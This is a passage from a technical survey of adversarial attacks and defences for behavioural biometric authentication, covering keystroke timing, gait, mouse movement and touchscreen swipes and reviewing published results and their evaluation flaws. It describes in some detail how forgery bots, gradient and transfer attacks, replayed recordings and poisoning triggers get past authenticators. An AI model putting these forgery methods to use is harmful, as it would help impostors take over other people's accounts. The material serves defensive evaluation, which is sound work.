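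t_{n−1} + δ_{n−1} < t_n + δ_n

Here t_n is the time of event *n* and δ_n is its delay. If two events occur at times 5 and 7 and the software delays the first by 6, it must delay the second by more than 4. The rule suits software that delays live typing. Malware that generates its own events can also move them earlier or overlap keys differently, so training under this rule would miss some of the changes it can make.

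The designer also has to specify whether the budget limits changes to the time of each event or to the length of each interval. In the three-timing scorer from the previous section, changing each interval by up to 5 milliseconds raised the score by at most 0.32. If the first press stays fixed and the other three events can each move by up to 5 milliseconds, the flight time and the second hold time can each change by up to 10 milliseconds, and the score can rise by 0.48.

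Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, puts the natural variability of human typing intervals at about 10 to 50 milliseconds. Monaco and Tappert put the clock precision of a standard desktop computer at about 16 milliseconds. A perturbation budget of 2 or 3 milliseconds would therefore cover little more than measurement noise.

Too large a budget removes the differences between people. Monaco and Tappert measured how often a classifier picked the right typist from 101 to 127 people, after random delays to both the training and the test data:

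| Largest delay | Short phrases | Copied sentences | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 86% | 71% |
| 50 ms | 41% | 79% | 62% |
| 100 ms | 27% | 67% | 51% |
| 200 ms | 16% | 53% | 36% |

An attacker's changes do more damage than random ones of the same size. A training budget of 50 milliseconds per event would train a password verifier to ignore changes that reduced this classifier's accuracy by a quarter even when they were random. Budgets of 10 to 20 milliseconds look like a more reasonable starting point, although the right value depends on how consistently the user types.

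### Silhouettes and motion sensors

The procedure for gait is the same, but the permitted changes differ. A silhouette pixel is either 0 or 1, so an attack can only add or remove whole pixels, rather than spread faint noise over every frame. During training, the search for attacks can use pixel values between 0 and 1, but it must round them before testing whether the attack worked.

An attacker still can't make tiny changes when the frames are averaged into a gait energy image. With 30 frames in a walking cycle, flipping a pixel in one frame changes the average by 1/30, or 0.033. The standard image budget of 8/255, or 0.031, would not allow even that. A limit on the number of altered frames makes more sense. If an attacker can alter three of the 30, each pixel of the average can change by up to 0.1, and a pixel that shows the body in every frame can only become darker. The temporal sparse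 attack on gait recognition likewise concentrates its changes in a few frames.

For motion sensors, the budget needs physical units. Accelerometers measure in metres per second squared and gyroscopes in degrees per second, so a single ε makes sense only after the designer has standardised each axis. Overlapping windows share readings, so the attack should alter the original stream before the software divides it into windows. Malware can change consecutive readings independently within the sensor's range, but a person who has to walk the altered pattern cannot, so training against a human imitator should also limit how much the alteration varies from one reading to the next.

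Some harmless changes are large, such as turning a phone by 30 degrees in a pocket, which can shift the accelerometer reading on one axis by 4.9 metres per second squared because part of gravity's pull is now measured on a different axis. A small perturbation budget does not cover a shift of this size, so designers should add rotated copies of the recordings to the training data with their labels unchanged.

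### When a small budget is the wrong model

The min-max objective protects the region within ε of each training sample, but an impersonator's input need not resemble their own usual behaviour, so they have no reason to stay in that region. Suppose an impostor's timings differ from the user's by 40 milliseconds on average and ε is 10 milliseconds. Training then covers typing close to the impostor's own and leaves most of the space between the two people's timings untested. Malware can submit any sequence of events from that space.

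A designer could start the search from many places, including other people's samples and randomly generated typing, and let it move anywhere the keyboard rules allow. The remaining limit on the attacker is how they deliver the typing. To defend against an attacker who types by hand, the training attack should look for timings that still pass, on average, after human error is added.

Qin and colleagues calculated this error for mouse movements. In the research they drew on, a person's cursor strayed from a moving target by a distance proportional to its speed. Small errors in speed add up to an error in position that grows with the square root of the number of points. Over a movement of 160 points, adding noise at each point with a standard deviation of 1.84% of the average speed reproduces the observed distance. The designer of a typing classifier could estimate the equivalent error by asking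 people to reproduce a set rhythm.

Condrey objects more broadly that adversarial training assumes a known set of bounded changes, but some attacks do not start by changing a legitimate sample. Condrey's detectors try to tell whether a person composed a text, and the attacker defeats them by copying out text written by AI, which produces real human timings. The nearest equivalent in identity verification is a synthetic forgery built from the victim's stolen timings.

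Designers can add synthetic forgeries to the training data, but the network may learn to recognise only their flaws. In Condrey's human data, the correlation between consecutive intervals was 0.087, while in two of the three kinds of forgery it was close to zero. Condrey expects that adversarial training might detect this flaw, and that an attacker could remove it by adding the missing correlation.

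### Forgeries labelled "impostor"

A wider search finds better forgeries, and the best ones look like the genuine user's typing. Labelling them "impostor" teaches the network to reject that user. Qin and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that adversarial training suits behavioural biometrics at all.

Suppose one small region of the timings contains 20 of the user's samples and 80 forgeries. If the network cannot tell them apart, the standard loss is lowest when it gives every sample there a 20% probability of being genuine. With a threshold of 50%, it rejects all 100. If the designer gives each forgery a tenth of the normal weight in the loss, the probability becomes 20/(20 + 8), or 71%, and the network accepts all 100. Weighting changes which samples are misclassified, here from the user's 20 to the 80 forgeries, but it cannot remove the overlap.

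In Condrey's results, human and forged typing overlapped so much that stopping more forgeries meant rejecting many human samples. Condrey's simplest detector accepts typing as human if the intervals vary enough. At the original threshold, it accepted every human sample and every forgery from a neural network trained on human typing. Raising the threshold enough to stop 41% of these forgeries also rejected 16.3% of human samples, and raising it enough to stop 68.8% rejected 52.7%. This detector relied on a single measurement, and a classifier with more features might separate the two groups better.

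One way to reduce the conflict is to keep generated impostors away from the user's samples. Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *DROCC*, do this for one-class detectors, which learn from normal samples alone. For each normal sample x_i, their method searches for the point x̃_i that the network most confidently takes for normal, then trains the network to reject it. Leaving out a penalty on the size of the weights, the loss is

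Σ_i [ L(f(x_i), normal) + μ · max L(f(x̃_i), anomalous) ],  with r ≤ ‖x̃_i − x_i‖ ≤ γ*r*

The generated point must lie between *r* and γ*r* from the sample, where γ is usually 2. In principle it should be at least *r* from every normal sample, but checking them all would be slow, so Goyal and colleagues check only the sample where the search began. They set the weight μ low in case some generated points are normal.

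For typing data, *r* has to exceed the user's ordinary variation. If 54 timings varied independently with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, two of the user's own samples would typically be about 208 milliseconds apart in the Euclidean norm. With a smaller *r*, training would label plausible genuine typing as an attack, but a larger *r* leaves a zone around the user where the network never trains against forgeries and where a good forger aims.

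### Few samples per person

The 21 people in the mouse data that Qin and colleagues used each completed at least 66 logins, but a real user may tolerate far fewer at enrolment. A network trained on so few samples can memorise them and the attacks around them. Setting some samples aside, as the recipe requires, leaves even fewer for training.

The impostor class has a different problem, which is that it includes everyone else and no dataset covers it. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a voice assistant that should respond to the word "Marvin". If its training data contain too few similar words, it may learn to detect only "Mar" and also respond to "Martha". A typing verifier trained against a handful of impostors could similarly rely on one timing that happens to distinguish them, and an attacker would need to copy only that timing. The attack used in adversarial training can expose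 such a shortcut.

Pooling people's data gives the network more to learn from, but it can also help attackers. *ROAST* (2026) studies detectors of tampered readings from patients' glucose sensors. Unusual but untampered readings came mostly from certain patients, and the paper argues that training on all patients alike may make a detector accept a wider range of readings as normal. Erratic typists could have the same effect on a detector trained on pooled typing data.

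Designers train a network such as TypeNet once, and a new user then enrols by supplying samples for comparison. Designers could do the adversarial training at the first stage, where data are plentiful. Accuracy would still depend on the number of enrolment samples. Acien and colleagues measured an equal error rate of 7.56% with one enrolled sample of 50 keystrokes, 4.80% with five and 3.73% with ten.

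Adversarial training may also reduce accuracy more for some people than for others. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined networks that find the same pedestrian in photographs from different cameras. These networks use appearance rather than behaviour, but they too have few samples for many people. The score was mean average precision, which is high when the right person's photographs rank first. Adversarial training lowered the average score across people from 84.13% to 66.10% and raised the standard deviation between people from 18.78 to 23.40 points. A typing system's average error rate could likewise hide a few users whom the system repeatedly rejects.

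### Behaviour that drifts

Even a well-fitted region of genuine typing goes out of date. In the eight-week password study by Parkinson and colleagues, every matching method had a higher equal error rate when seven weeks separated enrolment from login:

| Matching method | Same week | Seven weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer network | 14.6% | 25.5% |
| Gradient-boosted classifier | 17.2% | 27.0% |
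| Distance between timings | 21.0% | 33.1% |
| Recurrent network modelled on TypeNet | 27.2% | 37.1% |

Each week added about 1.7 percentage points to the probability of a wrong decision. A lockdown part-way through forced participants to switch from university computers to their own, which added only about half a point.

The study tested neither defence, but drift is likely to worsen the labelling conflict. A forgery that falls outside the user's range of typing in the first week may fall inside it by the eighth. A network that learned to reject that forgery would then reject the user. Training on genuine samples from several weeks would better show how the user's typing may change, and testing on a later week would show whether the defence speeds up the loss of accuracy.

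Enrolling the user again is the obvious remedy. If each user has a separately trained network, this means repeating the adversarial training. With a TypeNet-style system, the operator only replaces the enrolled samples. Some systems update themselves from logins they have accepted, so an attacker who is accepted can poison the stored pattern.

### Where distillation does not fit

A two-class verifier's soft labels carry little information. In *Linear Projections of Teacher Embeddings for Few-Class Distillation*, Loo, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2024) propose splitting each class into subclasses based on patterns in the teacher's internal representation. The student learns to predict the subclasses, and the system then adds up the probabilities within each class. In a typing verifier, the "impostor" class might split into groups of people with similar rhythms. The method improved accuracy by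 0.88% over the best alternative on a two-class text task, but they designed it to train small networks, not to resist attacks.

This kind of distillation does not work for a one-class detector, because a softmax over a single class gives exp(z/T)/exp(z/T), which is 1 for every input at every temperature. Most one-class detectors output a distance or an anomaly score instead.

TypeNet compares distances, so it has no class probabilities either. A designer could add a temporary layer that classifies the people in the training data, distil the whole network, and then remove the layer. But the apparent protection in the original distillation experiments came largely from vanishing gradients in the softmax. Removing the temporary layer also removes the softmax, so an attacker can follow the gradient of the distance.

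Another option is embedding distillation, which Loo and colleagues describe as a way to pass on the teacher's internal representation. It adds this term to the student's loss:

(1/*n*) · Σ ‖f_T(x_i) − W f_S(x_i)‖

Here f_T and f_S are the teacher's and student's embeddings, and the matrix W converts an embedding from one size to another. The term works without class probabilities, but it has no temperature. A student that copies an undefended teacher's embeddings will probably copy the teacher's weaknesses too.

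### Adversarial training with distances

Adversarial training needs only a loss that the attack can raise and training can lower, so it can work with anomaly scores and distances. *RODEO* (2025) applies it to image detectors, with generated outliers as the anomalous class. The paper scores detectors by how often they rank an outlier as more anomalous than a normal image, so guessing gives 50%. In one test, a detector without adversarial training scored 83.0% on unaltered images and 0% under PGD. With adversarial training, it scored 75.6% on unaltered images and 37.8% under PGD, which is still worse than guessing. On CIFAR10, a detector with adversarial training scored 87.4% and 70.2%.

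For embedding networks, Ke (2025), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, writes the loss for three samples:

L = ‖F(*x*) − F(*x*⁺)‖ + max(0, *m* − ‖F(*x*) − F(*x*⁻)‖)

F is the network, *x* and *x*⁺ come from the same person, *x*⁻ comes from someone else, and *m* is the margin. The attack alters the samples to raise this loss, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. The target is another embedding, which changes whenever the weights do, unlike a classifier's fixed label. Ke warns that training may therefore fail to converge.

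In Ke's general version, the attacker can alter all three samples. A login system is easier to defend because the enrolled samples are already stored, so the training attack should alter only the new one. For TypeNet, one training step would look like this:

1. Pair an impostor's sample with samples from the person whose identity the impostor claims.
2. Alter the impostor's key events to make the average distance as small as possible.
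3. Update the weights with the usual loss for two different people, max(0, α − *d*)²/2, which pushes the altered sample away.

With TypeNet's margin of α = 1.5, an impostor at a distance of 1.2 has a loss of 0.045. If the attack reduces the distance to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.5 and training pushes the impostor away much harder. The attack has to minimise the distance rather than maximise the training loss, because beyond a distance of 1.5 the loss and its gradient are both zero. An attack based on the loss would have no gradient to follow there, and the network would look robust because of gradient masking.

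Zhou and colleagues trained their pedestrian network in a similar way, but to resist an avoidance attack. The attack moves a photograph's embedding away from other pictures of the same person and towards those of the least similar person. They then combine the distance loss with an ordinary classification loss during training, although the system discards the classifier afterwards.

Discarding the classifier removes some of the robustness. Zhou and colleagues took an adversarially trained CIFAR10 network, froze everything except its final classifier, and retrained the classifier on unaltered images. Accuracy under PGD fell from 54.0% to 50.8% in a small network and from 53.1% to 50.2% in a larger one. The losses are modest, but they suggest that adversarial training should target the distances that the finished system will use.

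The results on Market-1501, a collection of pedestrian photographs, support this. The table gives mean average precision under two attacks on the distances, with a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Unaltered photographs | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.49% | 0.20% | 0.27% |
| Attacks on the classifier | 64.24% | 26.18% | 36.32% |
| Attacks on distances | 67.20% | 28.38% | 45.38% |
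| Full method | 68.50% | 31.99% | 50.13% |

The full method also generates extra photographs of people who have few, and softens the labels of attacked photographs by giving part of each label to the person the attack imitates. A designer of a typing classifier could soften labels in the same way for forgeries that come close to the genuine user. Zhou and colleagues report the best of three runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be partly due to chance.

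When Zhou and colleagues tested the full method on photographs from a different collection, its score under the first attack fell from 31.99% to 6.17%, and its score on unaltered photographs fell to 19.07%. An operator would need to run new attacks and accuracy tests before using a typing network on a population or type of keyboard it wasn't trained on.

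## How have the defences performed on mouse movement and drawing?

Attackers can often fool an undefended mouse classifier without seeing it. In 2019, Tan and colleagues tested three strategies for the malware attacker from the first section, who can only record the victim's mouse movements. They used two public datasets. Balabit has 10 people doing everyday work remotely, and TWOS has 23 usable participants from a stock-trading game.

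### Three attacks on undefended classifiers

In the simplest strategy, which is statistical, the attacker counts how often the victim's cursor makes each kind of step, records where movements begin, and then draws steps at random in the same proportions. In the imitation strategy, a recurrent network learns to predict the victim's next cursor position from earlier ones and then generates whole movements. The surrogate strategy is the transfer attack from the first section. The attacker trains the surrogate on the victim's recordings and on movements from the other dataset, then alters an arbitrary movement with repeated FGSM steps.

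The targets were a small convolutional network that reads cursor velocities and a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier, that reads 64 hand-designed features. They accepted the following shares of the attack movements:

| Attack | Balabit, SVM | Balabit, network | TWOS, SVM | TWOS, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 62% | 32% | 39% | 26% |
| Imitation | 38–54% | 55–69% | 38–39% | 39–41% |
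| Surrogate of a different design | 69–70% | 34–41% | 34–35% | 36–43% |
| Surrogate of the same design | 92% | 82% | 67% | 59% |
| *Genuine user's own movements* | 59% | 70% | 70% | 52% |

The last row comes from a separate test, in which the classifiers rejected 30% to 48% of the genuine users' movements. These rejections set the limit on imitation that Tan and colleagues describe, since a perfect copy of the user would pass only as often as the user does. Against the network on Balabit, the best imitation settings almost reached that limit. The limit does not apply to a gradient attack, which searches for any movement the classifier accepts. With a surrogate of the same design, the computed movements passed more often than the user's own in three of the four columns.

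In the same-design tests, the attacker also had data from the same people the target was trained on, but the shared design seems to have mattered more. When the surrogate was trained on the same people but had a different design from the target, the attack on Balabit succeeded 61% of the time against the SVM and 40% against the network, no better than with the other mismatched surrogates.

These classifiers were weak to begin with: their equal error rates ranged from 12.5% to 29.2%. The network had the highest rate, on TWOS. At the equal-error threshold, it would accept ordinary impostors on that dataset slightly more often than it accepted the statistical forgeries.

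Tan and colleagues suggest switching at random between two classifiers and comparing their rejection rates. On Balabit, the SVM rejected 8% of the movements computed against an SVM surrogate, while the network rejected 66%. For genuine users' movements, the rates were 41% and 30%, so a wide gap between the two classifiers could reveal an attack. The method relies on the attacker using a single surrogate, but an adaptive attacker could compute each movement against surrogates of both designs.

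Attackers can also work from recordings of the genuine user. *SCRAP* (2020) composes mouse movements for replay, and found that they transferred better between classifiers and were harder to defend against than generic adversarial attacks. *Adversarial attacks against mouse- and keyboard-based biometric authentication* extends the idea to typing. Lahrech and colleagues cite success rates of up to 87% for an attack on mouse authentication that reuses the genuine user's input. Training a classifier to ignore small perturbations gives little protection against such attacks, since the attacker submits movements the user really made.

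### Both defences on the same mouse system

Qin and colleagues tested both adversarial training and defensive distillation on data from 21 people who repeated a task of ten consecutive mouse movements. They built an authenticator for each of 18 people and used the other 17 as impostors in both training and testing. The remaining three played the attackers. In each attacker sample, the researchers replaced one of the ten movements with a computed one and added noise to simulate an attacker copying it by hand.

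The authenticator was a convolutional network followed by a recurrent one, with two outputs. Qin and colleagues applied both defences as the previous section describes, with T = 10 for distillation and one round of retraining for adversarial training.

The paper reports a "true positive rate" under attack. It counts a refused attack as a positive, so this is the attack rejection rate. The medians below come from its results for individual users:

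| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Mean attack rejection rate | Median attack rejection rate | Users with a rejection rate of 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 6 of 18 |
| Adversarial training | 87.6% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 6 of 18 |
| Defensive distillation | 89.6% | 11.8% | 0.2% | 9 of 18 |

Adversarial training quadrupled the mean rejection rate, and distillation more than doubled it. More than 80% of the attack samples still got past each defence, even though the attacker controlled only one movement in ten and copied it imperfectly.

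The accuracy figures for all three systems are probably too high, because the impostors in the test had also supplied training data. A classifier would usually have no training data from a real attacker.

### A few users account for most of the gain

Adversarial training worked very well for three of the 18 users, with rejection rates of 100%, 99.1% and 84.9%. Those three account for 81% of the total used to calculate the mean. The other 15 averaged 4.4%, compared with 4.9% without a defence. The rate rose for 11 users, fell for six and stayed at zero for one. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to six would occur about a third of the time.

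The result for distillation depends even more on one user, whose authenticator rejected every attack sample. Without that user, the mean for the remaining 17 is 6.6% with distillation and 3.4% with no defence. Distillation raised the rate for seven users and lowered it for eight.

The authenticators that rejected attack samples at the highest rates also lost a lot of accuracy. For the three users whom adversarial training protected, accuracy fell by an average of 9.5 percentage points, from 91.9% to 82.4%, compared with 2.6 points for the other 15. For the one user whom distillation protected, it fell from 96.5% to 82.1%. These losses are consistent with the authenticators having become stricter with everyone, including the genuine user, but accuracy cannot confirm this because it combines false acceptances with false rejections. Another user's authenticator lost 10.6 points under adversarial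 training and still accepted every attack sample, so a loss of accuracy does not guarantee protection.

Qin and colleagues left every threshold at its default value. Had they set each authenticator's threshold to give the same false rejection rate, they could have shown whether a defence had improved the classifier or only moved its operating point. An operator who wants a stricter system can raise the threshold without retraining the classifier.

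The labelling conflict that Qin and colleagues expected, described in the previous section, may have contributed to the losses. The average loss of 3.7 points is moderate, but several users had losses of around 10 points, which is consistent with such a conflict.

### Were the attacks recomputed for each defence?

Qin and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the authenticator, but they do not say whether they trained new attack generators against each defended network or reused those made for the undefended one.

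If the old generators were reused, the 19.5% for adversarial training is probably too favourable, because the attacks were aimed at a different network. An attacker who trained new generators against the defended authenticator would probably get more samples accepted.

If they did train new generators, the problem lies with distillation. A generator learns by following the gradient of the authenticator's output, and a distilled network can make that gradient vanish. The generator then learns nothing, and the authenticator seems robust. This could also explain the 100% rejection rate for the single user. Training the generator on the logits would show whether this happened.

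The low rates are easier to interpret than the high ones. The distilled authenticators of nine users accepted every attack sample, which counts against the defence however Qin and colleagues computed the attacks. A stronger attack could only have worsened the results for the other nine.

The paper also remarks that distillation is effective against white-box attacks and weak against attacks transferred from other networks. It cites Carlini and Wagner, but their white-box attacks defeated distilled networks on every image they tested. The mouse results don't support the remark either. If the generators were trained on the distilled authenticators, a white-box attack got 88% of its samples accepted. If they were trained on the undefended authenticators, the experiment was a transfer test and provides no evidence about white-box attacks.

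The experiment is also a limited test of adversarial training. The version described earlier attacks the updated network at every training step, while Qin and colleagues generated attacks against the original network and retrained once. A classifier trained that way may learn to recognise attacks from one generator but remain vulnerable to attacks from another. The modest result is therefore weak evidence of how well repeated PGD training would work on mouse movements.

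### Discarding the movements that are easiest to fake

Qin and colleagues' own defence is the filter mentioned in the first section, which passes only some of the ten movements to the authenticator. A small network scores the movements in each login and keeps the best two, three, four or five. Its training loss is

L = (1 − α) · l₁ − α · l₂ + β · l₃

Here l₁ is the authenticator's error when given only the selected movements, l₂ is its error when given only the discarded ones, and l₃ is its error on attack samples after filtering. Lowering L makes the selected movements informative and the discarded ones uninformative. It also makes the filter less likely to select movements for which a rough copy is enough to fool the authenticator. The weight α is the share of movements kept, and β sets the importance of resisting attacks.

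Qin and colleagues tested the filter against two attackers. One knew only the authenticator and attacked whichever movement fooled it most often. The other also knew the filter and attacked only movements that the filter would keep.

| Movements kept | Accuracy without attack | Rejection rate, filter unknown to attacker | Rejection rate, filter known to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.2% | 72.4% | 38.4% |
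| 3 | 75.1% | 67.4% | 31.6% |
| 4 | 80.9% | 65.8% | 30.3% |
| 5 | 85.1% | 46.3% | 28.4% |
| All 10 (no filter) | 91.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Much of the protection in the third column depends on the attacker not knowing about the filter, since an attack on a movement that the filter discards has no effect. When the attacker knows the filter, the rejection rate falls by roughly 40% to 55% of its value. The reduced rates are still above the 19.5% for adversarial training, but with 18 users the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level (one-tailed *p* from 0.064 to 0.243). The advantage over distillation is significant at every setting.

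The filter protects users more evenly than the other two defences do. When it kept five movements and the attacker knew about the filter, the median user's rejection rate was about 20%, compared with 5.7% under adversarial training, but accuracy fell by another 2.5 points. Keeping only two movements lowered accuracy by 21.1 points compared with no filter, which would make the system hard to use for logins.

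The comparison favoured the filter in one respect, because Qin and colleagues tuned its β value but report no similar tuning for distillation, which they ran only at T = 10. They chose the β with the highest attack rejection rate among those that kept accuracy close to that of a basic filter trained without attack samples.

Training on attack samples added less than discarding movements did. When the attacker knew the filter, the basic version already reached 24.5% to 32.7%. The largest apparent gain came when the filter kept four movements and the attacker did not know the filter. The mean then rose from 56.9% to 65.8%, but about 60% of that gain came from one user, whose rate went from 0.4% to 100%.

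Several individual rates in these tests are exactly a third or two thirds. An authenticator would produce these rates if it rejected every sample from one or two of the three attackers and accepted every sample from the rest. The results may therefore depend heavily on who played the attackers.

Even the attacker who knew about the filter could change only one of the ten movements. Malware that injects mouse events could replace all ten, so the filter would have no genuine movements to select. It could also optimise the movements against the filter and the authenticator together, including by influencing which movements the filter keeps. The rejection rates of 28% to 38% are likely to be upper limits for such an attacker.

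### Random projections for voice and drawing

Islam and Anam (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense in Behavioral Authentication Systems Through Random Projections*, report much larger gains from a defence that needs no attacks during training. They tested it on voice recordings from 86 people and drawing patterns from 193. Each voice record has 240 features and each drawing record has 65.

The user's device creates random matrices with entries of +1, 0 and −1 and keeps them secret. It multiplies each record *x* by a matrix R, which reduces the number of features, then uses the matrix's pseudo-inverse R⁺ to return to the original number:

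x̃ = R⁺R*x*

The reduction loses information, so x̃ differs from *x*. Islam and Anam treated the difference as noise and added the reconstructed records to the training data. They reduced the 240 voice features to between 75 and 100, and the 65 drawing features to between 50 and 60.

They describe the reconstructions as close to the originals, but how close they are depends on how many features remain. A random projection that reduces *d* features to *k* keeps, on average, about *k*/*d* of a record's squared length. By this estimate, the distance between a record and its reconstruction is 76% to 83% of the record's length for voice and 28% to 48% for drawing. These changes are much larger than the FGSM budgets in the same experiments, 0.001 for voice and 0.0001 for drawing.

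| Data | Validation accuracy, plain training | Validation accuracy, noisy training | FGSM success, plain → noisy | JSMA success, plain → noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 93.85% | 99.69% | 99.08% → 1.28% | 99.12% → 1.77% |
| Drawing | 81.21% | 99.88% | 83.37% → 1.07% | 83.46% → 9.27% |

The fall from 99.08% to 1.28% comes from a much easier test than the mouse experiment, though it looks far better than any result there. Islam and Anam computed the adversarial examples on the undefended classifier and then submitted the same examples to the defended one. This is a transfer attack, whereas adaptive evaluation requires new examples computed on the defended model.

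Islam and Anam argue that an attacker cannot build a similar model without the secret matrices. However, they also assume that the attacker can intercept the original records and knows how the device draws the matrices. Such an attacker could draw other matrices the same way and use them to train a surrogate. Anyone who obtained the defended classifier wouldn't need the matrices, because they aren't used at login and the classifier is an ordinary differentiable network. They leave the analysis of attackers with realistic knowledge to future work.

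There are also reasons to doubt the accuracy gains. Islam and Anam set aside 20% of the noisy data for validation, and versions of the same recording could be in both the training and validation sets. Each user also has their own matrices, which may leave a recognisable pattern in that user's training records. A classifier could learn this pattern instead of the behaviour and still score well on noisy validation data. Genuine users submit ordinary records when they log in, and Islam and Anam do not report accuracy on those separately.

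The reported attack success rates on the undefended classifiers are also odd. They fell as the perturbation budget grew, although a larger budget normally makes an attack easier. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on random noise, its error rate under a freshly computed FGSM attack hardly changed. Attacking the defended voice and drawing classifiers directly would show whether random projections work better than training on noise.

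### Generated swipes on touchscreens

*GANTouch* (Agrawal, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022) tested a touchscreen defence that is closer to adversarial training. It used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The researchers trained two GANs for each user, one to produce swipes like the user's own and one to produce swipes like other people's, and added both sets to the training data with the corresponding labels.

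Neither generator searches for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which is the main difference from adversarial training. The extra "genuine" swipes could widen the region that the classifier accepts, although the false rejection rate stayed between 2.9% and 4.5% with and without the GANs.

Agrawal and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on swipes from 117 people. Each decision used five consecutive swipes, described by 47 features each. In a population attack, they drew each feature at random around its average in other datasets. In a random-vector attack, they drew each one uniformly between 0 and 1. Every authenticator faced 10,000 samples of each kind. The false acceptance rates, across the four kinds of classifier, were:

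| Attack | Ordinary training | Training with GANs |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 24–34% | 9–20% |
| Random vector | 9–27% | 4–23% |

The classifiers accepted 7% to 12% of impostor samples in zero-effort attacks from the same dataset. They often accepted the random samples at a higher rate, even though these imitated nobody. This fits the earlier point that a classifier may accept regions where no natural behaviour falls. Training on generated data appears to have made the classifiers reject some of these regions.

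However, many of the attack samples could not have come from a finger. The features include a swipe's duration, its displacement and its velocity, which is displacement divided by duration. Sampling the three independently usually breaks that relation. A system that computes the features from raw touch events would never produce such a sample, so the attacks assume that the attacker can insert feature vectors after that step.

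Neither attack used gradients or took the GANs into account, so the results show resistance only to crude attacks. Agrawal and colleagues also found that people from other datasets got past the classifiers more often than people from the same dataset, and that the GANs reduced this difference. This matters because a phone thief normally comes from outside the training population.

### Newer mouse and touch systems

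Some recent touch systems collect richer data to make impersonation harder. *BioMoTouch* (2026) combines capacitive touchscreen signals with motion-sensor readings and reports an equal error rate of 0.27%. Its false acceptance rate stayed below 0.90% under several attacks, including artificial replication and mimicry of the user. These attacks depend on resembling the user, so more detailed sensor data makes them harder. A gradient attack doesn't need that resemblance, and additional inputs can give it more values to change.

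Lahrech and colleagues' poisoning experiments in 2026 included two touch tasks, browsing a gallery and tapping. For tapping, the poisoned classifiers accepted 41% to 48% of attack samples carrying the trigger pattern and 40% of ordinary impostor samples. For the gallery, they accepted 25% to 30% of attack samples and 32% to 36% of ordinary impostor samples. The trigger therefore helped the attacker a little with tapping and not at all with the gallery. Even before the poisoning, the false acceptance rates were 26% to 33%, too high for either system to protect a phone on its own.

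Mouse classifiers have become much more accurate since 2019. In *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication*, Li, Devlen and Hou (2026) turned each run of 125 mouse events into an image and gave it to a network already trained on photographs. One version of the image is a grid of the distances between every pair of cursor positions, with speed or velocity in the other colour channels. The best equal error rates from a single image were 5.21% on Balabit and 4.27% on TWOS, compared with 12.5% and 29.2% for Tan and colleagues' networks.

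The Balabit result depends on whether the network saw the impostors in training. With unseen impostors, the best rate rose to 12.70%. The rate for a simpler image, which plots the cursor's path across the screen, rose from 7.17% to 23.55%, perhaps because the network had learned which part of the screen each person tends to use. These tests involved only ordinary impostors, but an attacker who has recorded the victim's mouse could place movements in the same part of the screen.

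An adversarial test of this system would have to alter the mouse events. The grid has 15,625 distances, but all of them are calculated from 125 cursor positions, so moving one position changes a whole row and column. An attack that altered the pixels independently would almost always produce an image that no mouse movement could generate.

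## How have the defences performed on typing?

Neither defence appears to have been properly tested on typing. A brief literature search in December 2026 found no study that trained a typing verifier with PGD or defensive distillation and then tested it against adaptive attacks, though one may exist. Typing researchers have mostly tried a simpler method related to adversarial training, in which they generate forged typing in advance and train a classifier to reject it. How well this works depends heavily on which forgeries they choose.

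### Forgeries built from other people's typing

An attacker who has a leaked password but no recording of its owner's typing can still collect other people's typing. *Keystroke-Dynamics Authentication Against Synthetic Forgeries* (Stefan and Yao, 2010) introduced two bots that generate forgeries from such samples, and *Robustness of keystroke-dynamics based biometrics against synthetic forgeries* (Stefan, Shu and Yao, 2012) described them in detail. GaussianBot draws each hold time and flight time from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the other participants' samples. NoiseBot takes the mean and adds a random amount of up to half a standard deviation in either direction, so its timings vary only about 29% as much as the human ones.

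Twenty people typed each string 35 times, and the bots attacked ten of these people on three strings. An SVM accepted 1.5% of the bots' forgeries on average. In a separate test on the same strings, it accepted 3.4% of other participants' ordinary samples, so the bots did worse than people who were not imitating anyone.

However, each classifier faced only the bot whose forgeries it had trained on. Many participants also pressed a key before releasing the previous one, which the bots never did. Stefan and colleagues found the resulting negative flight times especially useful for telling people from bots, and thought bot writers had little incentive to imitate them. But a bot could imitate them by sampling negative flight times too and sending the key events in chronological order.

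Negi, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *K-means++ vs. Behavioral Biometrics*, gave the attacker several tries. Their targeted attack starts from many people's recordings of the victim's password, which an attacker could buy on a crowdsourcing site. The first try is the average of all the samples. For each later try, the attack picks one of the samples at random, with probability

D(*x*)² / Σ D(*x*′)²

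where D(*x*) is the distance from sample *x* to the nearest earlier try. If only three samples remained, at distances of 10, 20 and 40 milliseconds, their probabilities would be 5%, 19% and 76%. After a failure, the next try is therefore likely to be a quite different style of typing.

A second version, the indiscriminate attack, needs no recordings of the password. It combines timings for single keys and pairs of keys taken from other words. For example, Negi and colleagues took timings for the "mu" in "mustang" from "mutter" and "mumble". They generated 20,000 samples of each password this way and chose among them by the same rule.

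They tested both attacks on data from nearly 600 people, who had typed five common passwords 100 times each. Six of the classifiers were one-class models, trained only on the genuine user. The other three also trained on 50 samples from other people. The table shows the share of users for whom at least one try passed, with each threshold set at the equal error rate:

| Attack | Classifiers | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
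|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | One-class | 27–32% | 52–63% | 82–90% |
| Targeted | Two-class | 1–9% | 41–55% | 78–94% |
| Indiscriminate | One-class | 26–31% | 37–53% | 57–74% |
| Indiscriminate | Two-class | 1–10% | 31–54% | 56–82% |

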